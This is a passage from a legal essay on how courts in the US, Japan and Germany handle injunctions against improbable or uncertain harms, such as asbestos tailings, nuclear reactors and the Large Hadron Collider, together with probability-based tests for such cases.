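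That was a good reply, but it does not show that digging up the waste was safe. The order reduced a long-term danger to the village by creating a short-term danger to the workers, and the judges made the company responsible for doing the work carefully. They were reassured that some of the waste had already been moved safely once, from an illegal dump in Missouri.

### Justice Ryan's sliding scale

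Justice Ryan agreed with the result but objected to the majority's test. He reasoned that some harms are so devastating that courts should prevent them even if they are uncertain or contingent, and that under the majority's test, courts could not act in many of those cases until after the disaster. He proposed that the probability a claimant must show should fall as the potential harm becomes more severe.

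He found support for this in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, in the same comment that the company had cited for its "dangerous probability" test. He argued that without a sliding scale, someone could continue an extremely hazardous activity until he had brought a whole community to the edge of certain disaster. He would have closed the landfill on considerably weaker evidence than the village had produced.

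Only one judge took this view, so it is not binding even in Illinois. Ryan's reasoning is hard to fault logically, because a 30% chance of a bad smell counts the same as a 30% chance of mass poisoning under a threshold that ignores severity. In practice, though, people might use his reasoning to block anything that frightens them.

*Nicholson v. Connecticut Half-Way House, Inc.* (1966), decided by the Supreme Court of Connecticut, shows how a court can deal with that worry. An organisation had bought a three-family house on a residential street in Hartford, where it planned to lodge up to fifteen men on parole from the state prison. The men would have jobs or promises of jobs, a trained director would live with them, and the organisation's policy excluded sex offenders, drug addicts and alcoholics. The neighbours still feared that the men would commit crimes, and a trial judge permanently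 banned the plan.

The Supreme Court of Connecticut reversed the decision. It accepted that the neighbours' fear was genuine but said the fear "rests completely on supposition", since they had offered no evidence of specific acts or a pattern of behaviour that would harm them. Their complaint about falling house prices also failed, because the same fear was causing the fall.

The neighbours relied on an earlier case in which a court had stopped a town from opening a rubbish dump in a residential area. The judges answered that a dump is a "known quantity". The trial court in the earlier case had found that the dump would bring smoke, smells, rats and a risk of fire, all of which a judge could predict before it opened.

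The Hartford neighbours would still have lost under Ryan's sliding scale, because it lowers the probability a claimant must prove but still requires some evidence of what that probability is. They could have looked for crime figures from similar houses elsewhere, and they were free to sue again because the court limited its decision to "the present circumstances". The comparison with the dump is more troubling when an activity is new. A court can easily stop a familiar nuisance before it starts, but it will hesitate to stop something nobody has tried, even though the lack of experience may be a good reason to worry.

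### 67,000 tons a day

The judges in the Reserve Mining litigation had to decide what to do when nobody could estimate the probability of harm. From 1955, the Reserve Mining Company crushed low-grade iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, extracted the iron with magnets and flushed the waste, called tailings, into Lake Superior. It discharged about 67,000 tons a day. Minnesota had issued a permit in 1947 because it accepted the company's theory that the tailings would settle in a trough 900 feet deep.

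The federal government sued Reserve Mining in 1972, and three states and several environmental groups joined the suit. The case was at first about water pollution. Its focus shifted to cancer in June 1973, when the plaintiffs argued that the ore contained fibres like those of amosite, a form of asbestos, and that people were breathing them in Silver Bay and drinking them in Duluth and other towns on the lake.

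Asbestos was known to be deadly. Irving Selikoff, the plaintiffs' main medical witness, had studied asbestos workers and found five to eight times the expected number of deaths from lung cancer. But those workers had breathed thick dust in confined spaces. One estimate for Silver Bay was 0.0626 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, about an eightieth of what federal rules then allowed in a workplace. The Eighth Circuit's *Reserve Mining Company v. United States* (1974) explains that this estimate was very rough, and that the true figure could have been nine times higher or lower.

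The evidence about the water was weaker, since no study had shown that swallowing asbestos was harmful. Court-appointed experts examined tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least fifteen years, and compared it with tissue from Houston, where the water contained no asbestos fibres. The Duluth tissue was virtually free of fibres that could have come from the plant. Before seeing the results, Selikoff had said that such a finding would lead him to think there was no danger, "at least up to this point". The plaintiffs then argued that the samples were too small to settle the matter.

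The lack of proven illness around the lake was also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Selikoff's research indicated that asbestos cancers take at least twenty years to develop, and the plant had been running for only about nineteen when the trial ended. Even if the tailings were causing cancer, few cases would be expected by then.

On 20 April 1974, after 139 days of trial, Judge Miles Lord ordered Reserve to stop all its discharges immediately. He found that the discharges substantially endangered the health of people in Silver Bay and of those who drank from the western part of the lake. He also thought he had no alternative to closing the plant, because Reserve could afford to dump its waste on land but refused to produce a workable plan. According to *Toxic Waters*, an account in the magazine *Resources*, the order threatened 3,000 jobs and 12% of the country's iron ore output,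 and lasted less than three days.

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the order on 22 April. In June it extended the suspension by seventy days, provided that Reserve took prompt steps towards ending the pollution. The judges did not think "a bare risk of the unknown" could amount to proof. They accused Judge Lord of resolving every doubt in favour of safety, which they regarded as a policy choice for legislators. They also admitted that the plaintiffs could not improve their case, because the necessary medical knowledge did not exist. Minnesota and the federal government later asked for the suspension to be lifted, but the U.S. Supreme Court left it in place in *Minnesota v. Reserve Min. Co* (1974), with Justice Douglas dissenting.

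### A reasonable medical concern

In March 1975, the full Eighth Circuit unanimously held in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* that Reserve must stop polluting the air and the lake, even though the judges could not say that harm was more likely than not, or even forecast that cancer rates would rise. It was enough that the fibres gave rise to "a reasonable medical concern for the public health".

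They relied heavily on Dr Arnold Brown, a pathologist whom Judge Lord had appointed as an impartial expert. Brown said that as a scientist he could not predict that anyone in Silver Bay would get cancer, but as a doctor he could not accept people breathing and drinking a known human carcinogen when nobody knew a safe level. If he had to err, he said, he would err on the side of what was best for the greatest number.

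This ruling was consistent with the 1974 decision because the judges were now considering a different order. In 1974 they had considered whether the evidence justified closing the plant immediately, and they still thought it did not. They held that Judge Lord had abused his discretion by giving too much weight to unpredictable effects on health and too little to the predictable effects of closure. A union had argued that long unemployment was more certain to make families ill than the air or water was, and the judges thought this argument had some merit.

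The judges gave Reserve time instead. The company had offered to spend \$243 million on moving its tailings to land and cleaning up its air emissions. The judges allowed a reasonable period for Minnesota to approve a site, suggesting no more than a year after the appeals ended, and then a reasonable period for construction. If the state and the company could not agree on a site, Reserve would have a further year to close the plant. The judges treated the air emissions as more urgent because the evidence about inhaling asbestos was better. Reserve had to start planning and installing controls at once, and eventually reduce the fibres in the air to about the level in an ordinary city such as St Paul.

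The Eighth Circuit let the strength of the evidence determine how quickly Reserve had to act. This would not be possible under a rule that let courts grant an order only above a certain probability of harm. Either side could also ask for a different timetable if new research made the danger look more or less serious. For a danger that scientists are still studying, an adjustable timetable seems better than a choice between immediate closure and no order.

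But the extra time let Reserve keep putting tailings into the lake, at 67,000 tons a day or about 24 million tons a year. In January 1976 the appeals court removed Judge Lord from the case for bias and for deliberately disregarding its decision, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Reserve Mining Co. v. Lord* (1976). That October the court upheld a deadline of 7 July 1977, unless the parties resolved their dispute over the land site first. Appeals continued until 1980, when Reserve began dumping on land, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company*.

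Under the October ruling, a reasonable medical concern about an unproved danger could justify ordering Reserve to change its future conduct, but not fining it for past conduct. According to ELR's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976), the lower court had fined Reserve partly on the theory that such a concern amounted to the "material adverse effects" its permit prohibited. The appeals court rejected that theory but upheld the fines because the tailings had discoloured the water.

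### How statutes lower the threshold

The plaintiffs in Reserve Mining did better than most people who fear an unproved harm because they could rely on legislation. The federal water pollution statute of the time allowed an order against pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons". The Eighth Circuit concluded that Congress had used "endangering" in a precautionary sense, so evidence of potential harm was enough. Minnesota's definition of pollution likewise included water that was "potentially" harmful. The court based its order against the water discharge on this legislation rather than on the general law of nuisance, under which the plaintiffs might have had to prove more.

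Legislators can lower the threshold further by setting a numerical limit. Judge Lord found that Reserve had broken a Minnesota rule that allowed 30 milligrams of suspended solids per litre of discharge. Reserve's slurry was about 1.5% solids, or roughly 15,000 milligrams per litre, which was 500 times the limit. To enforce such a rule, the state only has to show that the discharge exceeds the limit. It does not have to prove that anyone is in danger, because the rule's authors have already decided how much pollution is too much.

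The most influential reading of "endanger" came from a dispute about lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", and the agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages. In January 1975 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule. The majority thought the only convincing proof of potential harm was harm that had already occurred. Judge J. Skelly Wright dissented, and the Eighth Circuit quoted his reasoning with approval less than seven weeks later.

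The full court in Washington then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), Wright, now writing for the majority, held that "endanger" depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, with no fixed threshold of probability. A small risk of great harm can therefore endanger the public as much as a large risk of lesser harm. Justice Ryan proposed the same idea for nuisance five years later. In 1977 Congress replaced "will endanger" with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger".

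*Ethyl* was in one respect an easier case than an ordinary lawsuit. The EPA had already studied the evidence and decided that lead was dangerous, so the judges had to decide only whether that conclusion was reasonable. A plaintiff who seeks an injunction against a neighbouring factory must persuade the court that her assessment of the danger is right, not just reasonable.

If the danger comes from waste, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) can help people in that position. It allows the EPA and, since 1984, private citizens to seek an order against anyone who contributed to the storage or disposal of waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". The words "may" and "endangerment" make the claimant's task easier, because she must show only that the waste may be dangerous, not that it will hurt someone. The word "imminent" can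 make it harder, depending on what has to be imminent.

The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted that word in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996). A restaurant company found oil contamination under its property in Los Angeles and spent \$211,000 on a clean-up that the county had ordered. Three years later it sued the previous owners to get the money back. It lost because RCRA lets a private claimant obtain an order to clean up waste or to stop causing the problem, but not repayment for a finished clean-up. The waste must also present a danger when the claimant sues, and the company had already removed it. The Court explained that the threat must exist now, although its effects may come later.

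A federal appeals court applied this in *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006). A chemical plant had released mercury into the Penobscot River for years, and two campaign groups sued its former owner. The company argued that the groups had to show a more certain and immediate harm, but the court required only a reasonable prospect of a serious, near-term threat. The threat had to be near, but the resulting illness or environmental damage could come much later. The judges upheld an order making the company pay for a scientific study of the river, which was a sensible remedy because the main problem was that nobody knew how bad the contamination was. The case ended in a 2022 settlement in which the company agreed to pay at least \$187 million towards cleaning up the river.

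This reading solves part of the problem that the test in *Fletcher v Bealey* poses for a grave harm whose timing is unknown. If the dam above the village holds back toxic sludge, the villagers could argue under RCRA that the threat already exists because the wall is weak today, even if no engineer can say when it will fail. They cannot use the Act if the dam holds back clean water, even though a collapse would still drown them.

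### The same expected death toll

The plant with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people has the same expected death toll as the plant certain to kill 100. If the claimants can prove these figures, a court would probably treat the two plants as follows.

| Test | 1% chance of 10,000 deaths | 100 certain deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Harm more likely than not | No order | Order |
| Illinois Supreme Court majority: "highly probable" | No order | Order |
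| Justice Ryan's sliding scale | Probably an order | Order |
| Eighth Circuit in 1975: reasonable concern | Probably an order, with time to comply | Immediate order |
| *Ethyl*: probability and severity | Danger | Danger |
| RCRA, if the danger comes from waste | Probably an order, if the threat exists now | Order |

Only *Ethyl* comes close to treating the two plants alike, and even Wright did not require anyone to multiply probability by severity. Ryan also said only that the required probability should fall as the harm grows, not how fast. A judge who wanted to treat equal expected tolls equally would need a more exact rule. She might intervene whenever the expected number of deaths is at least ten. If an accident would kill $N$ people, the claimant would then have to prove a probability of at least

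$$p = \frac{10}{N}$$

The threshold is 10% for an accident that would kill 100 people and 0.1% for one that would kill 10,000. Both plants would be well above the threshold.

The problem arises when the possible death toll is larger. If an accident would kill ten million people, the required probability is one in a million, and hardly any evidence could show whether the true probability is one in a million or one in a billion. A claimant could then win by describing a large enough disaster. Wright avoided this in his 1975 dissent by requiring, in the Eighth Circuit's summary, more than "a remote possibility". This excludes the most far-fetched claims, but it also means that the severity of the harm stops counting below some probability, which he did not specify.

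The rule also requires an estimate of the probability. The neighbours of the plant with a 1% risk have one, but at Silver Bay the experts could not say whether the fibres would cause a thousand cancers or none, so the Eighth Circuit had no figures to multiply. It asked instead whether the doctors' concern was reasonable, how serious the consequences would be if they were right, and how long Reserve needed to put its waste somewhere else.

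## Reactors and a particle collider: injunctions against unlikely catastrophes

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In the following years Japanese judges ordered power companies several times to keep reactors shut, without finding that another accident was likely. Appeal judges later lifted the best-known of these orders. Around the same time, people in Europe and America sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that they feared could destroy the Earth, and they all lost. In both sets of cases the feared harm was enormous and improbable. The results differed mainly because nobody disputed that a reactor is dangerous, and because Japanese courts required the power companies to present their case first.

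### Ohi and Takahama

On 21 May 2014 the Fukui District Court ordered Kansai Electric Power not to restart two reactors at its Ohi plant. Almost 200 people had sued, according to World Nuclear News' *Court rules against restart of Ohi reactors*. They relied on their "personal rights", which Japanese judges derive from the constitution to protect life and health. A threat to these rights can justify an injunction, so the plaintiffs did not have to wait for an injury, as they would in a negligence claim.

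An editorial in The Japan Times (2014) reports that the court found "structural deficiencies" in the plant's protection against severe earthquakes. The court held that a restart would violate the right to life of every plaintiff living within 250 km of the plant, the greatest distance the effects reached in simulations of a worst-case accident. The Kanazawa branch of the Nagoya High Court overturned the order in July 2018 because it considered the remaining danger negligible. Kansai had already restarted both reactors, because the order did not bind it during the appeal.

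A temporary injunction binds immediately, so the orders against Kansai's Takahama plant had more effect. Judge Hideaki Higuchi, who had decided the Ohi case, issued one in April 2015. His court called the safety standards adopted after Fukushima "too gentle and lacking rationality". JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, said that the court gave no grounds for this and that "it is the court that lacks rationality". Another judge lifted the order that December, and Kansai restarted one of the two reactors.

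On 9 March 2016, the Otsu District Court granted a separate injunction to 29 residents of the neighbouring prefecture of Shiga. Kansai shut down Takahama-3 the next day. Takahama-4 was already off because of a fault. According to JAIF's *Otsu District Court Once More Rules against Operation of Takahama-3 and -4* (2016), no Japanese court had previously stopped reactors that were in operation.

The Otsu judge was worried about the reactors' design, their resistance to earthquakes and tsunamis, and the evacuation plans. He objected that Kansai "has not sufficiently explained that safety is secured", even though the regulator had approved the reactors. He did not find that a disaster was probable. The same court confirmed the order in July 2016, and the Osaka High Court lifted it on 28 March 2017.

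### Who has to explain first

The Otsu judge could ask for an explanation because of a Supreme Court ruling from 1992. Residents near the Ikata nuclear plant had asked the courts to cancel a reactor's licence. The Supreme Court ruled that in principle the residents had to prove that the government's approval was unreasonable. But because the government held all the safety documents, it first had to show, with evidence, that its judgment was reasonable. If it could not, the court would presume that the judgment was unreasonable. The residents lost, but lower courts later applied the same approach to power companies in injunction cases. The company must show that its safety case is reasonable before the residents have to prove a specific danger.

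This is sensible because the people who run a dangerous site know far more about it than their neighbours do, a problem the villagers of Wilsonville also had. It is hard to decide how much the company must show. In Otsu, the regulator's approval was not enough. In Osaka, Judge Ikuo Yamashita accepted Kansai's evidence that it had planned for the largest earthquake and tsunami, and he thought officials were making real efforts on evacuation. The Japan Times (2017) reports that he then held that the residents had to prove any specific danger, which they had not done.

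The two courts considered the same reactors a year apart, and neither had to estimate the chance of a meltdown. Under the Japanese approach, a sceptical judge can close a reactor because of a gap in the company's explanation, while a more trusting judge will leave the residents with a burden of proof they can hardly ever meet.

### A volcano 130 kilometres away

The Ikata plant was back in court in 2017 over the risk from Mount Aso, a volcano about 130 km away across the sea. On 13 December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court ordered Shikoku Electric to keep its one operable reactor there shut until the end of September 2018. The court reasoned that if Aso erupted cataclysmically, a pyroclastic flow (a fast-moving cloud of hot gas and ash) might reach the plant. Energy Voice quotes the judge's view that this possibility was "not small enough". According to CNIC's *Hiroshima High Court's ruling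 suspends operations at Ikata Nuclear Power Plant*, an account by a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, the company had failed to prove the reactor would be safe in such an eruption.

How small was it? According to Asahi Shimbun's *Uncertain future for nuclear policy after high court ruling*, the court focused on one massive eruption 90,000 years ago and did not consider how often large eruptions occur. If Aso erupted on that scale once every 90,000 years on average, the chance of an eruption during a reactor's forty-year life would be about

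$$\frac{40}{90{,}000} \approx 0.04\%$$

That is about 1 in 2,250, which is not obviously too small to worry about for a nuclear accident. But a flow that could travel 130 km would also kill most of the people in its path, with or without a reactor at the end of it. A judge weighing the benefit of an order should therefore count only the additional harm that the plant's radiation would do to survivors and people further away.

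The same high court cancelled the order on 25 September 2018, a few days before it would have expired. The Japan Times (2018) notes that the order was the first by a Japanese high court against a nuclear plant since Fukushima. The company restarted the reactor a month later. In January 2020 the high court stopped it again, at the request of three residents of another prefecture. A lower court had turned them down because it considered a big eruption during the reactor's lifetime improbable. The high court lifted this second order in March 2021.

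Residents have since won elsewhere. World Nuclear News' *Japanese court rejects safety approval of Ohi units* reports that in December 2020 the Osaka District Court struck down the government's safety approval of the Ohi reactors because the guidelines underestimated the largest possible earthquake. The residents had not asked for a temporary injunction, so the reactors could keep running. In March 2021 the Mito District Court barred the Tokai 2 reactor from operating because of poor evacuation plans, and in May 2022 the Sapporo District Court barred the Tomari plant from operating because of poor tsunami protection. In March 2025, however, district courts in Hiroshima and Matsuyama refused to stop Ikata. The Japan Times' *Shikoku Electric again ordered to halt Ikata nuclear reactor over volcano risk* (2020) reports that power companies have generally got rulings against them overturned on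 appeal.

### The risk that citizens have to bear

In 1978, Germany's highest court considered how safe a reactor must be. The government had issued a first permit for an experimental fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, a type that produces plutonium as it runs. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An administrative court thought parliament should have set more definite rules for such a dangerous reactor, and referred the question to the highest court.

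In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act, which it read as requiring the best possible protection. The probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still the more serious the consequences would be. But the Act allows officials to license a reactor even if nobody can rule out an accident with absolute certainty. The court held that all citizens have to bear the remaining "residual risk", which comes from the limits of human knowledge, as part of living in a technological society.

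This approach adds a minimum probability to Justice Ryan's sliding scale from the Wilsonville case. Below that minimum, the law requires no further precautions, however grave the harm. The court did not give a figure for the minimum. It left the assessment to the executive, which can keep adjusting safety measures as knowledge improves, and told parliament to reconsider if new dangers emerged. The Otsu residents would have struggled to win under this approach, because a German judge would mainly have asked whether officials had kept up with the science.

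Germany finished the reactor in 1985, but despite the decision, the state government never let it start, and the site is now an amusement park.

### The collider suits that never reached the physics

CERN, the European physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider, a 27 km underground ring in which two beams of protons collide at almost the speed of light. Some theories predict that the collisions could create microscopic black holes. Nearly all physicists expected these to evaporate at once, if they appeared at all. Cosmic rays have also caused similar collisions in the atmosphere throughout the Earth's history with no visible ill effects, which suggested that the black holes would be harmless even if they did not evaporate. Critics were not reassured, because nobody had ever observed a black hole evaporating.

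CERN was the most obvious defendant, but its treaties with Switzerland and France give it immunity from those countries' courts and require it only to provide arbitration or something similar. Two residents of Hawaii, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, therefore sued the U.S. Department of Energy and other bodies, including CERN, in March 2008. They feared black holes, "strangelets" (lumps of a hypothetical matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself) and hypothetical particles called magnetic monopoles. They made the narrower legal argument that the American agencies should have prepared an environmental impact statement, which federal law requires before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment.

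In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii held that US involvement in the Large Hadron Collider was not a "major federal action", which would have required an environmental impact statement. The United States had paid \$531 million of the \$5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9%, and had a seat but no vote on CERN's council. She therefore dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. Even if the plaintiffs had won, they would have gained only a pause while officials wrote the statement.

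The appeal failed on different grounds. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), a three-page ruling, the Ninth Circuit held that Wagner had no standing because a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. The judges added that the American government did not control the collider and that nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so an order would have changed nothing. The ruling is not a binding precedent, and the judges did not discuss the physics. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reports that the European Court of Human Rights refused to block the planned launch in September 2008 but left a complaint about the right to life for later.

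### The German complaint and the missing mechanism

Germany's constitutional court did consider what a person who fears the end of the world has to show. A German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 km from CERN, thought that in the worst case the Earth had less than five years left. She sued the German government, a member of CERN, to make it press for limiting the collider's energy to a level that older machines had already used safely, until experiments had refuted the warnings. She lost in the administrative courts and then complained to the constitutional court.

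The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) did not reject her case on timing or jurisdiction. It accepted that she could not wait for a full trial, because the collider would reach the energy she feared before the trial ended. The law as the court stated it also seems to favour her. The greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and a disaster of "apocalyptic" size must be practically impossible according to the current state of science. The court left open whether the state's duty of protection extends to dangers created by an international organisation.

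She failed because she had not shown a danger. The judges required at least a coherent account, of a reasonable scientific standard, that explained how the experiment could cause the harm and addressed the counterarguments. Part of her account relied on ideas that she admitted nobody had published or even worked out in outline. General distrust of the laws of physics was not enough, and neither was the fact that no experiment had refuted her warning. The size of the disaster did not excuse her from explaining how it would happen, because otherwise anyone could block any research project by inventing a catastrophe to fit it.

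The judges distinguished Kalkar because everyone in that case agreed that plutonium is deadly and disputed only whether engineers could contain it, whereas the government denied that the collider posed any danger. The same distinction explains much of the difference from Japan. It is reasonable to make a Japanese power company explain first why its reactor is safe, because a reactor core is an undisputed hazard. It would be odd to impose that duty on everyone who is merely accused of endangering the planet.

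The judges ruled the complaint inadmissible and did not themselves decide that the collider was safe. They held that the government had to consult the available science and properly assess the risk, that it had done so, and that judges are in no position to settle a scientific controversy. The last point is more questionable, because the government had relied on the prevailing view among physicists, and most of the physicists who knew enough to judge had an interest in the result.

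### Experts with a stake

In the law review article *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) asks what a judge should do if a suit like this ever got past the jurisdictional obstacles. He first had to find authority for stopping an activity merely because it is too risky. His best example is *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.*, a 1946 decision of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. A Kentucky coal company was removing the pillars that held up its mine, and a railway feared landslides onto its track. The trial judge refused an injunction because a slide would kill people only if it happened to meet a train. The appeals court reversed the decision, accepting that the odds were against a disaster but saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

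So at least one American court has ordered protection against an improbable catastrophe. It cannot have meant "at whatever odds" literally, because that standard would also have required it to close the railway. Only the timing was improbable. The trial judge had found that slipping and subsidence were possible and even probable, and understanding the danger of a landslide to a train required no new theory.

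Evidence about black holes, unlike evidence about landslides, is too technical for a judge to follow. The main safety paper for the collider, by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, was so technical that one CERN theorist doubted whether physicists from other fields could follow it. A judge would normally rely on expert witnesses, but Johnson points out that every expert here had a personal stake, because they all feared for either their livelihoods or their lives.

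American judges screen scientific evidence using factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), but these don't help much here. One factor is whether anyone can test the theory, and the only way to test the critics' theory was to run the machine. Another is whether the relevant scientists generally accept the theory. These scientists didn't, but the lawsuit was about whether they had judged their own experiment properly.

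Johnson therefore suggests that judges should examine the people and the process, which they are used to doing. He proposes four questions:

1. Is the underlying theory too new or unstable to rely on?
2. How likely is a mistake in the particular scientific work?
3. Could groupthink or self-deception have led honest people astray?
4. Did anyone have an interest in the answer?

He found several reasons for concern. In 1999 physicists said that accelerators would be too weak to make black holes for the foreseeable future. By 2001 theorists had shown that the new collider could make black holes if space has extra dimensions. The safety argument then became that the black holes would evaporate, but a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004. By 2008 the argument relied partly on the survival of eight white dwarfs, dense old stars that dangerous black holes would already have destroyed. The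 safety paper cited a single source for five of the eight.

His most striking example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an earlier accelerator on Long Island. Four physicists, three of whom planned to run experiments on it, reviewed its safety. Under one set of assumptions, they put the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth at less than 1 in 5,000, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive at the time, a 1 in 5,000 chance would have meant 1.2 million expected deaths. After Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, criticised their reasoning, they revised the figure to 1 in 50,000 and stopped saying what level of risk was acceptable.

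Court procedure suits this kind of inquiry because lawyers can demand internal documents and question scientists under oath about what they privately thought. But the approach has a serious weakness: almost any large research programme would look bad under it, since specialists usually know one another, depend on the same funding and believe in their work. A judge who finds all this has reason to trust their assurances less, but still can't tell how likely a disaster is if they are wrong. Johnson did not say whether a court should have stopped the collider.

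### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate these two issues with a simple formula. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is really the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Call the report's figure $r$. Let $f$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, and $c$ the chance of catastrophe if it is. The true probability is

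$$(1 - f) \times r + f \times c$$

Suppose one such argument in a thousand is seriously flawed, and that if this one is, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe happened, by far the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the argument.

Flaws of this kind are common enough to matter. The three philosophers cite a statistical study of medical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in the leading journals. Errors can occur in the theory, the model that applies it, or the calculations. In the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954, the error was in the model. The designers left out the reactions of one form of lithium, so the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the 4 to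 8 they had predicted, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The safety case for the Long Island collider also had a gap. One of its arguments was that the Earth and other bodies have survived billions of years of collisions with cosmic rays. But people can only observe that their planet has survived if it has, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Nobody published a correction until the collider had been running for five years. The corrected estimate of the risk was still less than one in a trillion per year.

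Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in ten million, given a world population of 6.5 billion. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure.

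That is a fair demand, but the number is very hard to estimate and may well be far below 0.15%. A flaw in a proof that a bridge will stand does not usually mean that the bridge will fall. The 2008 safety case also had three layers. The first was that the black holes would evaporate. The second was that if they did not, they probably could not lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown charged ones to be harmless. The third was that even if they could lose it, the survival of dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter. A single mistake would not have defeated all three. The philosophers praised this structure and asked for further analysis by people from outside physics, not for a ban.

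Their formula is most useful for assessing claims that a probability is extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster. No human argument is that reliable, and a judge who hears such a figure should ask how often such experts are wrong.

### Minimising the cost of a mistaken ruling

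Courts have a formula of their own for deciding under uncertainty. John Leubsdorf, a law professor, argued in 1978 that a judge who has to rule on a preliminary injunction before hearing all the evidence should try to minimise the irreparable harm from a wrong decision. Judge Richard Posner turned this into algebra in *American Hospital Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd.* (1986), a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor. Let $P$ be the chance that the claimant will win at trial, $H_c$ the irreparable harm to her if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and $H_d$ the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. The judge should grant it if

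$$P \times H_c > (1 - P) \times H_d$$

To apply this to a collider, a judge needs a figure for the risk. Ord and colleagues report that one safety study of the Long Island machine put the chance of a strangelet disaster below two in a billion per year, which comes to 1 in 50 million over ten years. This was an upper limit and not a best guess, but suppose that a judge accepts it. With eight billion people alive today, the expected number of deaths is

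$$\frac{1}{50{,}000{,}000} \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 160$$

Few courts would ignore a factory that was expected to kill 160 people. Studies of the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs suggest a value of about \$5 million per life, so the expected harm is \$800 million. Suppose all the risk arises before the trial ends, and delay would cost the laboratory \$900 million, roughly CERN's budget for 2008. The judge should then grant the injunction if the claimant's chance of winning is above 53%.

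If the judge corrects for possible flaws and raises the risk to one in a million, the expected deaths rise to 8,000 and the harm to \$40 billion, and a 2.2% chance of winning is then enough. The result depends almost entirely on an adjustment that nobody can check. Posner's calculation for the Long Island collider has the same defect. He found that the collider would lose society \$100 million overall, but Johnson changed two of the inputs to equally plausible values and got a gain of \$1.1 billion.

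The formula is also easy to misapply, because $P$ is the chance of winning the case, not the chance of the disaster. If the law at trial requires harm to be "highly probable", as in Illinois, a plaintiff who can prove only a 1 in 50 million risk will lose. Her $P$ is close to zero, and multiplying it by 160 deaths, or by 8,000, won't get her an injunction. The formula helps only where the law already lets the gravity of a harm make up for its low probability. In federal court she would also have to satisfy *Winter v. NRDC*, which requires irreparable harm to be likely.

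### Would any imagined doomsday win?

Suppose someone claims that a new radio telescope has a 1 in 50 million chance of attracting hostile aliens who will kill everyone. The expected death toll is again 160. If courts multiply small probabilities by large harms, it seems a claimant can always win by inventing a large enough harm. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story about an unarmed mugger who persuades his victim to hand over his wallet by promising an absurdly large reward.

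One answer is that the problem does not arise when the risk is substantial. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives this answer for artificial intelligence, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That may be right, but it does not help the collider's opponents, because their case depended on tiny probabilities.

Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world, but since nobody can describe how it would, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. A claimant needs some reason to think that acting is more dangerous than not acting.

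Defendants can also invoke a remote catastrophe. Stephen Hawking said that the collider was "vital if the human race is not to stultify and eventually die out". A judge who gives full weight to the catastrophe the claimant fears must do the same for the one the research might prevent. In practice, this removes most of the advantage of describing an enormous disaster.

The German judges' requirement of a coherent mechanism is the most practical of these replies, because a court can examine the proposed mechanism. It rules out the claims about the aliens and the pencil but still allows claims about reactors and landslides. However, it can also exclude a real danger that nobody yet understands. Before Castle Bravo, a fisherman asking a court to enlarge the exclusion zone would have been unable to explain what the neglected lithium would do, because even the bomb's designers did not know.

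A court could order something less drastic than closing the laboratory. Kent recommended that society agree on acceptable limits of risk well before an experiment, and that the debate include experts with no stake in the experiment. Francesco Calogero, another physicist, suggested that one team assess the danger objectively while a second tries to prove the experiment unsafe. A court that doubts both the warning and the reassurance could require a review of this kind before the machine reaches full power. The review would cost far less than closure, so a judge could reasonably order it on much weaker evidence.

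## Lliuya v RWE: a one per cent flood risk

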